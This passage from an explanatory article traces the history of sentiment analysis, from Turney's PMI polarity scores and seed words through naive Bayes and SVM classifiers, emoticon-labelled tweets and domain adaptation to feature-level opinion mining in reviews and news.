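"Local branch" occurs more often near "excellent" than near "poor", but only because "excellent" is the more common word, so its polarity is 0. The three scores average 0.33, which is above zero, so the program classifies the review as a recommendation.

In a real review that advised against Bank of America, the 17 phrases included "unethical practices" at −8.5 and "direct deposits" at 5.8, and the average was −1.2. (Turney used natural logarithms for these figures, which changes the scale but not the sign.)

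Turney tested the method on 410 reviews from Epinions, a website where anyone could post. Without training on labelled reviews, the program classified 74% correctly, compared with 59% for always guessing that the writer recommended the product.

| Subject | Reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 75 | 84% |
| Banks | 120 | 80% |
| Travel destinations | 95 | 71% |
| Films | 120 | 66% |

Turney explains the gap by saying that a good car is usually the sum of good parts, whereas a good film can be full of unpleasant events. Holidays are like films in this respect, since a resort can have good beaches and still disappoint. One reviewer gave *The Matrix* five stars and enjoyed a character who seemed "even more evil", but "more evil" scored −4.4. Another reviewer disliked *Pearl Harbor* but described planes swooping out of "blue skies", which scored 1.3. Because the errors went both ways, adding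 a constant to every film's score did not help.

The examples make this explanation plausible, but the accuracy figures exaggerate the difference between film reviews and the others. Always guessing "recommended" would have been right for exactly half of the film reviews and 62% of the others, and Turney's program scored about 16 percentage points higher than that on both groups.

### Fourteen seed words

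These results did not show how well PMI could judge individual words. In their 2003 study, Turney and Littman tested this with 3,596 words that the General Inquirer's dictionary labels positive or negative. They replaced "excellent" and "poor" with fourteen seed words, which are words whose polarity the researchers specify in advance:

- **Positive:** good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior
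- **Negative:** bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior

A word's score is the sum of its PMI with the positive seeds minus the sum of its PMI with the negative seeds. The sign gives the polarity, and the size indicates both how strong the word is and how far to trust the result. The program could therefore skip the words with the mildest scores. Turney and Littman repeated the test with three collections of text of very different sizes:

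| Words classified | About 100 billion words of text | About 2 billion | About 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 76.1% | 61.3% |
| Strongest 75% | 90.7% | 81.8% | 63.9% |
| Strongest 50% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |
| Strongest 25% | 97.1% | 89.9% | 68.7% |

With the largest collection of text, the program's accuracy rose above 95% when it skipped the milder half of the words. With the smallest collection, its accuracy was not much better than the 55% it would have got by calling every word negative, and the size of a word's score did not reliably show whether the program had classified the word correctly.

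On Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown's 1,336 adjectives, PMI reached 87% accuracy with the largest collection. But it needed about 2 billion words to roughly match their method's accuracy with 21 million. A conjunction is stronger evidence than closeness, but it is much rarer, and closeness works for nouns and verbs too.

The method used unlabelled text, but its accuracy depended heavily on people choosing good seed words. Turney and Littman had picked fourteen that are positive or negative in almost any context. When they replaced each one with a dictionary word of the same polarity and similar frequency, such as "commission" for "excellent" and "pick" for "poor", accuracy fell sharply.

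Averaging word scores can also hide a sentence's meaning. One Epinions reviewer advised using Bank of America only if you like "the feeling of a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in your pockets". "Stranger's" and "sweaty" had negative scores, but "warm" was so strongly positive that the sentence averaged 0.15, higher than a sentence by a customer who loved the local branch. The score for "warm" was reasonable, since the word is usually favourable, but the program could not recognise the sarcasm.

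A later test was much less encouraging. *Methods for Creating Semantic Orientation Dictionaries* (Taboada, Anthony and Voll, 2006) used AltaVista to score 1,719 adjectives from 400 Epinions reviews. Of the 521 also in the General Inquirer's lists, 68% had the right polarity. Averaging the adjectives' scores in each review, with more weight on some parts of the text than others, classified only 53% of reviews correctly. Using Turney and Littman's scores for the General Inquirer's words instead raised this to 64%, so part of the problem was that many of the 1,719 adjectives expressed no opinion.

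AltaVista then withdrew its NEAR operator. Taboada and colleagues switched to Google and counted pages that contained both words, however far apart, and agreement with the General Inquirer fell to 47%. The counts also changed from day to day. Over eight days, the score for "solid" ranged from 0.8 to −2.7, while "fantastic" was negative every time. Taboada and colleagues suggested that a fixed collection of text might be a better source than a search engine.

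### From PMI to word vectors

The methods so far look for words that occur together, but two words can be similar without often occurring together. A critic who calls a performance "superb" has little need to call it "excellent" as well, yet both words occur near "performance", "meal" and "service". Turney and Littman also tried latent semantic analysis, which compares the contexts in which words occur. With the 10-million-word collection, it classified 65% of the General Inquirer's words correctly, compared with 61% for PMI. For the quarter of words with the strongest scores, the figures were 82% and 69%.

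A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program calculates from the words that appear near a given word, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The program word2vec, from 2013, made such vectors popular. It learns by telling real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg showed that this training leads back to PMI. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

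- Suppose two words occur together *n* times in the text, and the program also generates *m* random pairings of them. The best estimate of the probability that a given pairing is real is *n* / (*n* + *m*).
- The program makes its own estimate by multiplying the numbers in one word's vector by those in the other's and adding up the products. It converts this sum, *x*, to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).
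- The two probabilities are equal when *x* = log(*n* / *m*).
- The expected value of *m* depends only on how common the two words are and on *k*, the number of random pairings for each real one. Substituting it gives *x* = PMI − log *k*.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough. Shorter vectors approximate the PMI values, and word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs.

Turney's method and word2vec therefore use the same statistic but learn different things from it. Turney supplied two seed words, "excellent" and "poor", to define a scale, so his program gives each phrase a single number for its polarity. Subtracting the phrase's PMI with "poor" from its PMI with "excellent" also removes whatever the two words have in common. Word2vec has no seed words, and its vectors mix polarity with topic, grammar and everything else that affects a word's surroundings. Researchers have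 to add seed words or ratings to extract polarity from the vectors.

*Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016), by Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, describes SentProp, a program that links each word to the words with the most similar vectors. It then simulates a random walk along these links from ten positive seed words, and another from ten negative ones. A word scores as positive if the walk from the positive seeds is more likely to reach it.

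Using about 20 million words of American English from the 2000s, SentProp scored a randomly chosen positive word higher than a randomly chosen negative one 84% of the time, compared with 71% for Turney and Littman's PMI method. On financial documents, where the correct answers came from Loughran and McDonald's specialist list, the figures were 92% and 86%. So a program could recover much of a specialist dictionary from twenty seed words and text in that field.

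Hamilton and colleagues also built separate dictionaries for 250 Reddit communities and for each decade from 1850 to 2000. "Soft" had a very different polarity among sports fans than among collectors of toy animals. More than 5% of the English words that carry sentiment switched polarity over the 150 years, including "terrific", which was once strongly negative.

Pretrained models also encode polarity, although nobody labels it during their training. Such a model has a fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary and combines it with the surrounding words to produce a new vector for each occurrence. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the fixed vectors of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, into 200 clusters. One cluster centred on "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", and another on "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing". In the first, 95%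 of the words with human valence ratings were below 5 on a scale of 1 to 9, compared with 38% of all rated words in the vocabulary.

However, only 27 of the 200 clusters had an unusual distribution of valence, and one of the others grouped "sadness" with "excitement". Polarity is one of many things the vectors record, but it seems fairly stable. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared the direction from unpleasant to pleasant words in English, Polish and French vectors and found it largely shared, most clearly between English and Polish.

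The model starts with the fixed vectors and adjusts them to each sentence, so it can represent "unpredictable" differently when the word describes steering than when it describes a plot. A program with one score per word cannot do this. Researchers can also ask an LLM for a rating instead of using the vectors, as *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) did with ChatGPT-4o.

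### Opposites in similar company

Antonyms make polarity harder to infer from context. People use "hot" and "cold" about the same things, such as water and weather, so the two words appear in similar contexts and have similar vectors. A program that passes polarity between words with similar vectors can therefore give "bad" some of the score of "good". Antonyms also complicate the evidence from conjunctions. Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown found that when words other than "but" joined adjectives of different polarity, the adjectives were direct opposites far more often than chance would predict.

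Mohammad describes two kinds of remedy. Researchers can change the training to push words of opposite polarity apart, or they can adjust the vectors afterwards. Both methods need outside information about polarity, such as star ratings or seed words.

Newer models still have difficulty distinguishing synonyms from antonyms. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared synonym pairs with antonym pairs in several sets of vectors and found that their cosine similarities had much the same distribution. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes a large network of Turkish synonyms, cites evidence that the problem persists in the vectors of recent language models.

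*Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) showed that word vectors contain information that distinguishes synonyms from antonyms, although cosine similarity does not reveal it. A classifier has to learn the distinction from labelled pairs, and some published results partly reflect memorization of particular words. Luisto lists a 2024 system with an F1 of 0.90 when the same words could appear in both training and test pairs, and 0.79 when they could not.

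Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three language models to tell whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, a general and a specific term (in either order), or unrelated. They tested it on words it had not seen in training. At the best layer of each model, the classifier recognised 68% of antonym pairs in the tiny Pythia-70M, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity barely distinguished antonyms from synonyms in any of the three models.

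This shows that Llama 3.1 contains the information, but not that the model uses it when generating text. Recognising that two words are opposites is also not enough to determine which one is favourable. Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown used word frequency to decide that, and Turney and Littman used their seed words.

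## Classifiers trained on labelled text

A classifier learns the weight of each word from labelled texts. People no longer have to judge words one by one or choose seed words, but they need hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. Most classifiers of the 2000s represented a text as a bag of words, which records the words in the text but not their order.

### Film reviews and word lists

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, tested whether standard methods for sorting documents by topic could also sort them by opinion. They used film reviews from an internet newsgroup, keeping only those with a rating in stars or numbers. They labelled each review by its rating, then used a program to delete the rating from the text. To stop a few prolific critics from dominating, they took fewer than 20 reviews per critic for each label. This left 2,053 reviews, from which they randomly drew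 700 positive and 700 negative ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

The first experiment tested how well a simple word list would do. Two graduate students in computer science each chose words they expected to find in positive and negative reviews, and a program counted the matches.

| Word list | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| First student: 5 positive words, 5 negative | 58% | 75% |
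| Second student: 11 positive, 6 negative | 64% | 39% |
| Researchers, after looking at word counts: 7 positive, 7 negative | 69% | 16% |

A tie usually meant that a review contained none of the listed words. "Dazzling" and "unwatchable" clearly signal an opinion, but few critics use them. The researchers' list also included "still" and the question mark, which hardly anyone would think of, but critics use them in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing" and "What was the director thinking?" The 69% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had looked at the test reviews too.

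A longer word list does not necessarily help. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (Gritta, 2019) applied a dictionary of 8,223 terms to 2,000 film reviews and got 64% accuracy, the same as the second student's 17 words. Giving strong words five times the weight of weak ones and adding "n't" as a strongly negative term raised accuracy to 69.7%.

To test the classifiers, Pang and colleagues divided the 1,400 reviews into three equal parts. They trained each classifier on two parts and tested it on the third, so that it was never tested on reviews used to train it. They repeated this until every part had served as the test, and reported the average accuracy across the three tests.

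### Naive Bayes on four invented reviews

The simplest of their three classifiers, naive Bayes, calculates how probable each label is, given the words in the text. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(label | text) = P(label) × P(text | label) / P(text)

P(text) is the same for both labels, so it does not affect which is more probable. P(text | label) is a problem, because almost every review is unique and nobody can count how often it occurs. The "naive" step is to assume that, once the label is known, each word occurs independently of the others. The probability of the text is then a product:

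P(label | text) ∝ P(label) × P(word₁ | label) × P(word₂ | label) × …

The program can estimate each of these factors by counting. For a given label, the estimate is

P(word | label) = (occurrences of the word + 1) / (total words + size of the vocabulary)

where the counts cover only the training texts with that label. Adding 1 gives a small probability to words that have not yet occurred with a label. Without it, a single such word would make the whole product zero.

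Suppose the training texts are these four reviews:

- **Positive:** "moving story, superb cast"
- **Positive:** "superb, funny story"
- **Negative:** "dull story, weak cast"
- **Negative:** "weak, dull ending"

Each label has seven words in total, and the vocabulary has eight different words, so every denominator is 15. The new sentence is "superb cast, weak story".

| Word | P(word \| positive) | P(word \| negative) | Ratio |
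|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 3/15 | 1/15 | 3 |
| cast | 2/15 | 2/15 | 1 |
| weak | 1/15 | 3/15 | 1/3 |
| story | 3/15 | 2/15 | 1.5 |

The two labels are equally common, so P(label) cancels out. The ratios multiply to 1.5, so "positive" is 1.5 times as probable as "negative", or 60% to 40%.

"Superb" and "weak" cancel exactly, so the result depends on "story", which expresses no opinion. It counts as favourable only because it occurs in both of the positive reviews but only one of the negative ones. With thousands of reviews, most such accidents even out, but some remain because some neutral words do occur more often in praise of a certain kind of film.

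The independence assumption is false. "Spice" and "Girls", for example, tend to occur together, and naive Bayes counts them as separate pieces of evidence. This makes its probabilities too extreme, but it still chooses the correct label whenever that label has the larger product.

### Maximum entropy and support vector machines

All three classifiers can be written as a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

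Here x₁ is 1 if the first word of the vocabulary occurs in the review and 0 otherwise, w₁ is that word's weight, and *b* is a constant. A score above zero means "positive". In naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of its ratio, so "superb" would get log 3 and "weak" would get −log 3. Each weight depends only on how often that word occurs with each label.

A maximum entropy classifier sets all the weights together. It chooses weights that reproduce how often each word occurs with each label in the training reviews, and otherwise keeps the label probabilities as even as possible. If two words always occur together, it divides the weight between them. With two labels, the method is the same kind of regression that Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown used to judge pairs of adjectives.

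A support vector machine (SVM) also sets the weights together, but by a geometric rule. Each review is a point in a space with one dimension for every word, and the points where the score is zero form a flat boundary. The SVM chooses the boundary that separates the positive reviews from the negative ones with the widest gap to the nearest reviews on either side. This leaves room for new reviews that differ a little from the training reviews. Only the nearest reviews, called the support vectors, determine the boundary. If no boundary separates the reviews perfectly, most versions allow some reviews on the wrong side but penalize them.

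### Results on the 1,400 reviews

Pang and colleagues tried each classifier with several kinds of input, including the 16,165 words that occurred at least four times and the 16,165 most frequent word pairs, or bigrams.

| Input | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, counted each time they occur | 78.7% | – | 72.8% |
| Words, present or absent | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| Words and bigrams | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
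| Bigrams only | 77.3% | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| 2,633 adjectives | 77.0% | 77.7% | 75.1% |
| 2,633 most frequent words | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.4% |

Every classifier beat the best word list, which had an accuracy of 69%. They also did much better than Turney's program, which scored 66% on a different set of film reviews, though that program had no labelled examples to learn from. The choice of classifier mattered less. The SVM scored 82.9% and naive Bayes 81.0%, a difference of about 27 reviews out of 1,400.

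Recording only whether a word was present worked better than counting it, and for the SVM the difference was ten percentage points. Earlier work on sorting documents by topic with naive Bayes had found the opposite. Pang and colleagues suggest that a document's topic shows in the words that the author repeats, whereas one "superb" is enough to express an opinion. Naive Bayes treats each repetition as new evidence. If the invented sentence contained "superb" twice, the probability of "positive" would rise from 60% to 82%, although the writer might only be repeating the point. Word counts probably made the SVM less accurate for a different reason. The researchers had scaled the counts so that every review's vector had the same length, so large counts for words such as "the" would have shrunk the values for rarer and more informative words.

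To handle negation, the program added the tag "NOT_" to every word between a negative, such as "not" or "didn't", and the next punctuation mark. "The film is not very good." became "The film is not NOT_very NOT_good." The classifier could then learn separate weights for "good" and "NOT_good". Surprisingly, removing the tags lowered accuracy only slightly on average, probably because many tagged words were too rare for the program to learn much about them.

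All three classifiers did worse with adjectives alone than with the same number of frequent words of any part of speech. This was also unexpected, because the students had chosen almost only adjectives. Marking whether a word came from the beginning, middle or end of a review did not help either.

### Reviews that reverse their direction

The best score was still lower than the 90% or more that the same methods had reached in identifying some topics. Pang and colleagues read the reviews to find out why and saw a common pattern, which they called "thwarted expectations". One critic writes that a film "should be brilliant", praises its plot and actors, then says it "can't hold up". Another spends most of a review of the Spice Girls' film complaining about the group and calls the plot a mess, but ends with "But I loved it."

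A bag of words for the film review contains four or five signs of a positive opinion and one of a negative opinion, but doesn't record which came last. Recording word order would not be enough, because a reader also knows that "should be" introduces a hope and that the actors' talent is separate from the film's quality. The researchers concluded that a program would need to identify what each sentence was about.

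Pang and Lee (2004) tried a simpler version of this idea in *A Sentimental Education*, removing the sentences that expressed no opinion before classifying the review. For example, "The protagonist tries to protect her good name" contains "good" but describes the plot. To train a program to recognise such sentences, they collected 5,000 snippets from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. They did not have to label these by hand, and a naive Bayes classifier distinguished the two kinds with 92% accuracy.

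They then tested the whole system on 2,000 film reviews, with ten parts instead of three. Keeping only the opinionated sentences, about 60% of the words, raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 82.8% to 86.4%, a statistically significant gain. An SVM reached 87.15% on the full reviews and 86.4% on the shortened ones, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers used only the discarded sentences, accuracy fell to 71% for naive Bayes and 67% for the SVM. Plot description therefore contains some information about the verdict, but much less than the opinionated sentences do.

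Opinions tend to appear in neighbouring sentences, so a sentence's neighbours can help to label it. Pang and Lee therefore assigned a penalty to each possible labelling of a review's sentences, which increases when a label goes against a sentence's own score and when two nearby sentences get different labels. The average review had 32 sentences, which allows over four billion labellings, but a network-flow algorithm finds the one with the lowest penalty without trying them all. Considering neighbours produced more informative extracts, although the improvement was significant only when an SVM had scored the sentences.

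SVM accuracy on full reviews rose from 82.9% in the 2002 study to 87.15% in the 2004 study. Part of the rise probably came from more training data, since each classifier was trained on about 930 reviews in the first study and 1,800 in the second.

### Word pairs and 50,000 reviews

In 2011, Andrew Maas and colleagues at Stanford released a much larger collection of 50,000 reviews from the film website IMDb. It has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, and it became the standard test for film reviews (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026, *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*). No film occurs in both halves, so a classifier cannot benefit from learning that reviews of a certain film are favourable. The collection also leaves out reviews with middling ratings, which makes the task easier than judging unfiltered reviews.

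*Baselines and Bigrams*, a 2012 paper by Sida Wang and Christopher Manning, tested classifiers on the IMDB movie reviews. A support vector machine (SVM) that used single words classified 86.95% of the reviews correctly. Adding bigrams raised this to 89.16%, or about 550 more of the 25,000 test reviews. Multiplying each word or bigram by its naive Bayes weight before training the SVM raised accuracy to 91.22%, which neural networks later exceeded.

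In 2002, bigrams had not helped at all, and a likely reason is the small amount of training text. A pair such as "not funny" may occur in only a handful of 930 reviews, too few to give it a reliable weight, but in hundreds of reviews in a set of 25,000. Gritta's results fit this pattern, since adding bigrams on 2,000 reviews raised the SVM's accuracy from 85.03% to 86.59%, a smaller gain than on the IMDb set.

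### Emoticons as free labels

Most tweets have no star rating, so in 2009 Alec Go, Richa Bhayani and Lei Huang, also at Stanford, used emoticons as labels. They treated a tweet with ":)" as positive and one with ":(" as negative, a method called distant supervision. According to *A Heterogeneous Graphical Model to Understand User-Level Sentiments in Social Media* (2019), they collected 800,000 tweets of each kind for training and labelled 182 positive and 177 negative tweets by hand for testing. The emoticons are missing from the text, according to TensorFlow, a software library that distributes the data. If they had stayed in, a classifier could have learned the emoticons and ignored the words.

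Go and colleagues' classifiers, which used single words with or without bigrams, labelled 80% to 83% of the test tweets correctly. The test set had only 359 tweets, so each figure could be off by about four percentage points in either direction. It also had no neutral tweets, which are common in real use.

Emoticon labels are less reliable than they seem. Boia, Faltings and colleagues asked Twitter users to judge emoticons, words and whole tweets. An emoticon usually matched the feeling of the whole tweet, but it matched the accompanying words only slightly more often than chance. People evidently add emoticons to express something the words leave out, such as whether "My sister is coming tomorrow" is good or bad news.

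A classifier can learn from such labels because there are so many of them. If a word occurs in 1,000 tweets and 550 of those have a smile, the lean towards "positive" is unlikely to be chance, even though nearly half of the labels disagree with the majority. Words that lean neither way get weights near zero, so they have little effect on the result.

Researchers still use the approach for languages with few labelled texts. *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) describes a program that labels tweets by their emojis and uses those tweets to build word lists. It correctly labelled 66% of tweets in English, 68% in Sepedi and 63% in Setswana, the last two being languages of southern Africa. The program is meant to save annotators work, but they would still have to correct about a third of its labels. Accuracy was highest in Sepedi, probably because 84% of the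 Sepedi tweets had an emoji expressing a feeling, compared with 47% in Setswana.

### The NRC-Canada system

By 2013 researchers had a shared test for tweets. Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues, in *SemEval-2013 Task 2*, describe a competition in which 44 teams took part. One task was to label whole messages as positive, negative or neutral. The winning system, which Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Zhu (2013) describe in *NRC-Canada*, was an SVM that learned from 9,912 labelled tweets. Its inputs included:

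- sequences of one to four words, and of three to five characters
- negation tags like those of 2002
- capitals, repeated punctuation, emoticons and stretched words such as "soooo"
- scores from three dictionaries that people had compiled and two that a program had built

The team used Turney's measure to build the two automatic dictionaries. For the first, they applied it to 775,000 tweets, replacing "excellent" and "poor" with hashtags such as #good and #terrible. For the second, they applied it to Go and colleagues' 1.6 million tweets, using emoticons instead of hashtags. They then trained the SVM on hand-labelled tweets to use the resulting word labels.

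The organisers scored systems by the average of F1 for positive and F1 for negative messages. They tested them on 3,813 tweets and also on 2,094 text messages, for which they supplied no training examples. Mohammad and colleagues removed one group of inputs at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Inputs | Tweets | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.690 | 0.685 |
| All except dictionaries | 0.604 | 0.597 |
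| All except word and character sequences | 0.618 | 0.673 |
| All except negation tags | 0.672 | 0.662 |
| All except emoticons, capitals, punctuation and stretched words | 0.692 | 0.683 |
| Single words only | 0.396 | 0.393 |

Dictionaries contributed more than anything else. A training set of about 10,000 tweets contains only a fraction of the words people use to praise and complain, and the dictionaries supplied missing words. By contrast, Gritta found that adding a dictionary's words to a classifier trained on long film reviews made almost no difference, since the reviews already contained nearly all of them.

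Leaving out the emoticons and punctuation did not reduce performance on tweets, probably because the character sequences contained the same information. *Sentiment Analysis of Short Informal Texts* (Kiritchenko, Zhu and Mohammad, 2014) describes a later version that used separate dictionary scores for words in negated contexts and reached 0.705.

### Suicide notes, one at a time

*Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes* (Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues, 2008) used the 66 suicide notes that Ogilvie, Stone and Shneidman had compared in pairs in 1966. It tested whether a trained classifier could recognise a genuine note as well as mental health professionals could. Five professionals were right 71% of the time. The many algorithms tested had accuracies from 60% to 79%, and the main result was 78% for a type of SVM.

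The difference between 78% and 71%, about five notes, was not statistically significant. Picking the best of many algorithms also makes a lucky score more likely. The short paper doesn't explain how the researchers separated the training notes from the test notes.

The algorithm's inputs are more informative than the comparison. Genuine notes were longer, averaging 120 words against 66, and the algorithm did best with word counts, parts of speech and measures of reading difficulty. Three professionals had also marked emotions such as anger and hopelessness in the notes, but accuracy fell when the researchers added these, even though the professionals who classified the notes had relied mainly on emotion. The 1966 study had similar findings.

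Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing* (2010), giving the same notes to 11 professionals and 31 trainee psychiatrists. The paper's summary reports 63% for the professionals, 49% for the trainees and 78% for the best algorithm, while its results section gives 61%, 51% and 74%. This time Pestian and colleagues call the algorithm's lead over the professionals significant. However, their margins of error seem to reflect how much the scores varied when they resampled the same 66 notes, which is a poor guide to how the algorithm would do on other notes. The algorithm had also learned from labelled notes, whereas the people presumably had only their general experience.

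The researchers eventually wanted to predict which emergency department patients would attempt suicide again. Telling genuine suicide notes from imitations by healthy volunteers is a different task, because all of these patients may be in real distress.

### Losing accuracy in a new domain

A classifier's weights fit the kind of text it learned from, which researchers call its domain. The word "story" determined the classification in the invented example, but it would not help to classify a review of a kettle. Other words switch between positive and negative, as "unpredictable" does when it describes a film's plot and then a car's steering. Read and Carroll, in *Weakly Supervised Techniques for Domain-Independent Sentiment Classification*, note that several studies had found that classifiers perform well only when the training and test texts match in domain, topic and period. Gosai and colleagues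 still listed the problem as unsolved in 2026.

In 2007, John Blitzer, Mark Dredze and Fernando Pereira measured how much accuracy classifiers lose in a new domain, using Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. A classifier trained on kitchen appliance reviews labelled 87.7% of other kitchen reviews correctly. One trained on electronics reviews got 84.0% of the kitchen reviews right, and one trained on book reviews got 74.5%. Across all twelve pairings of different domains, the average loss was 9.1 percentage points.

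The obvious remedy is to label new examples, but this takes time and money for every domain. Blitzer and his colleagues developed a method, structural correspondence learning, that mainly uses unlabelled reviews:

1. The program selects "pivot" words that are common in both domains and strongly associated with a label in the old one, such as "excellent".
2. Using unlabelled reviews from both domains, it learns to predict from the other words in a review whether each pivot occurs there.
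3. Words that predict the same pivots probably play similar roles, so the program combines them into a small number of shared features. "Engaging" in a book review and "sturdy" in a kitchen review might contribute to the same one.
4. It adds these features to the labelled reviews from the old domain, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to the new domain.

The pivots work much like Turney's "excellent" and "poor", except that the program chooses them. The method raised accuracy from 74.5% to 78.9% when a classifier trained on book reviews was tested on reviews of kitchen appliances, but lowered it from 70.9% to 68.6% in the opposite direction. It reduced the average loss to 5.8 points, or to 4.9 points with 50 labelled reviews from the new domain.

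Read and Carroll tried to reduce the need for labelled text by testing methods that use only seed words and unlabelled text. Such methods usually score lower than a classifier working in its own domain, but their accuracy tends to fall less when the domain changes.

The NRC-Canada system scored almost as well on text messages as on tweets without retraining, perhaps because the two are similar in length and style. Its dictionaries transferred better than its word and character sequences, whose weights came from labelled tweets. The dictionaries added about 0.087 to the score on both kinds of text, while the sequences added 0.073 on tweets and only 0.012 on text messages. The manually compiled dictionaries helped more on text messages than on tweets, but removing the one built from hashtags raised the text-message score from 0.685 to 0.703.

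## Finding what an opinion is about, and reading it in context

One label for a whole review does not show a manufacturer which part of a product customers dislike. From 2003 onwards, researchers wrote programs that divide a text into separate opinions and record what each one is about and sometimes who holds it. These programs must classify single sentences and phrases, which contain fewer clues than a whole review, so misreading one word can reverse the result.

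### Opinions about product features

*Mining the peanut gallery* (Dave, Lawrence and Pennock, 2003) described a tool that searches the web for a product and lists its attributes, with an overall opinion of each. To find the attributes, it looks for frequent two-word phrases that begin with "the". For the beer Amstel Light, these included "the taste", "the flavor" and "the calories", but also "the best", which is not an attribute.

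The tool judged sentences with classifiers trained on reviews from C|net, a technology website. They classified about 85% of whole reviews correctly but did poorly on sentences. Of 600 sentences from web pages, 356 were ambiguous, expressed no opinion or were about something else. On the other 244, the accuracy of different versions ranged from 57% to 68%, while always guessing "positive" would have scored 71%. The same phrase can also indicate different opinions in a review and in a single sentence. A review that contains "the only problem is" is probably favourable, because the customer has only one complaint, but the sentence itself is a criticism.

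A year later, Hu and Liu, in *Mining and Summarizing Customer Reviews* (2004), presented a program that needs no labelled reviews. It works as follows:

1. The program identifies each word's part of speech and keeps the nouns and noun phrases, since these usually name a product's features.
2. It selects nouns, and combinations of nouns, that occur in more than 1% of the sentences. Customers tell different stories about a camera, but they use the same few words for its parts.
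3. It discards combinations whose words are usually scattered across the sentence, and single words that rarely occur outside a longer feature. For example, it drops "life" if it already has "battery life".
4. It collects every adjective from the sentences that mention a feature.
5. It finds the polarity of these adjectives with WordNet, a database of synonyms and antonyms. Hu and Liu supplied 30 adjectives of known polarity, such as "fantastic" and "dull". An adjective gets the same polarity as a synonym on the list, or the opposite polarity to an antonym, and then joins the list. The program repeats this until the list stops growing.
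6. It looks for rarer features in sentences that contain a known adjective but no frequent feature, and takes the nearest noun. "The software that comes with it is amazing" adds "software".
7. It counts 1 for each positive adjective in a sentence and −1 for each negative one, reversing the value if a word such as "not" is within five words. If the total is zero, it counts only the adjectives closest to the features. If that also gives zero, it copies the polarity of the previous sentence.
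8. It lists the features, with the number of positive and negative opinions about each and the sentences that express them.

Hu and Liu's sample summary of a digital camera has 253 positive and 6 negative opinions of the picture quality, and 134 positive and 10 negative opinions of the size. The counts matter because a complaint from 50% of people is not the same as one from 5%, as Liu's research page *Opinion Mining, Sentiment Analysis, and Opinion Spam Detection* points out.

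To test the program, Hu and Liu read the first 100 reviews of each of five electronic products and listed the features that customers had an opinion on, an average of 69 per product. They then compared the program's list with their own after each stage:

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent nouns | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| After discarding scattered combinations | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| After discarding parts of longer features | 0.67 | 0.79 |
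| After adding rarer features | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The program found 69% of the sentences that expressed an opinion, and 64% of the sentences it selected expressed one. Many errors came from customers' stories about using the product, which mention features and contain adjectives but do not show whether the customer was satisfied.

Its accuracy on the polarity of sentences averaged 84%, ranging from 73% for a DVD player to 95% for one of the cameras. These figures are hard to interpret because Hu and Liu do not report what share of the opinions were positive. Some of their reviews came from C|net, where Dave and colleagues had found about five times as many positive reviews as negative ones, so always guessing "positive" might also have scored well.

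The program could not find a feature that the customer did not name, such as a camera's size in "While light, it will not easily fit in pockets". It also missed opinions expressed with verbs, as in "I highly recommend the camera", and could not identify what "it" referred to in "it is quiet but powerful".

### Whose opinion, and the polarity of a word in its phrase

Most reviews give only their author's opinion, while news reports contain the opinions of many people, sometimes in one sentence. In "African observers generally approved of his victory while Western governments denounced it," the two opinions have the same target, the victory, but different holders and opposite polarities. For the MPQA (multi-perspective question answering) Opinion Corpus, a collection of news articles, annotators marked such expressions by hand, along with the holder and target of each opinion.

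Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, in *Recognizing Contextual Polarity in Phrase-Level Sentiment Analysis* (2005), added polarity labels to 15,991 expressions in the corpus. Annotators had to interpret the whole sentence before labelling an expression. When a speaker said that an enemy had "not succeeded" in breaking the will of a valiant people, they labelled the phrase as positive. Two annotators agreed on 82% of a sample of 447 expressions (kappa 0.72), and on 90% when the researchers excluded cases that either annotator had found uncertain.

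The purpose of these labels was to separate a word's polarity in the dictionary from its polarity in a particular phrase. In one article, Philip Clapp of the National Environment Trust sums up the views of environmental groups, who see "no reason at all to believe" that the polluters will become reasonable. Five words in the sentence have a polarity in the dictionary, but only one of them keeps it:

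| Word | In the dictionary | In the sentence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | positive | neutral | part of a name |
| well | positive | positive | Clapp sums up the views "well" |
| reason | positive | negative | follows "no" |
| polluters | negative | neutral | only identifies the companies |
| reasonable | positive | negative | describes what nobody expects to happen |

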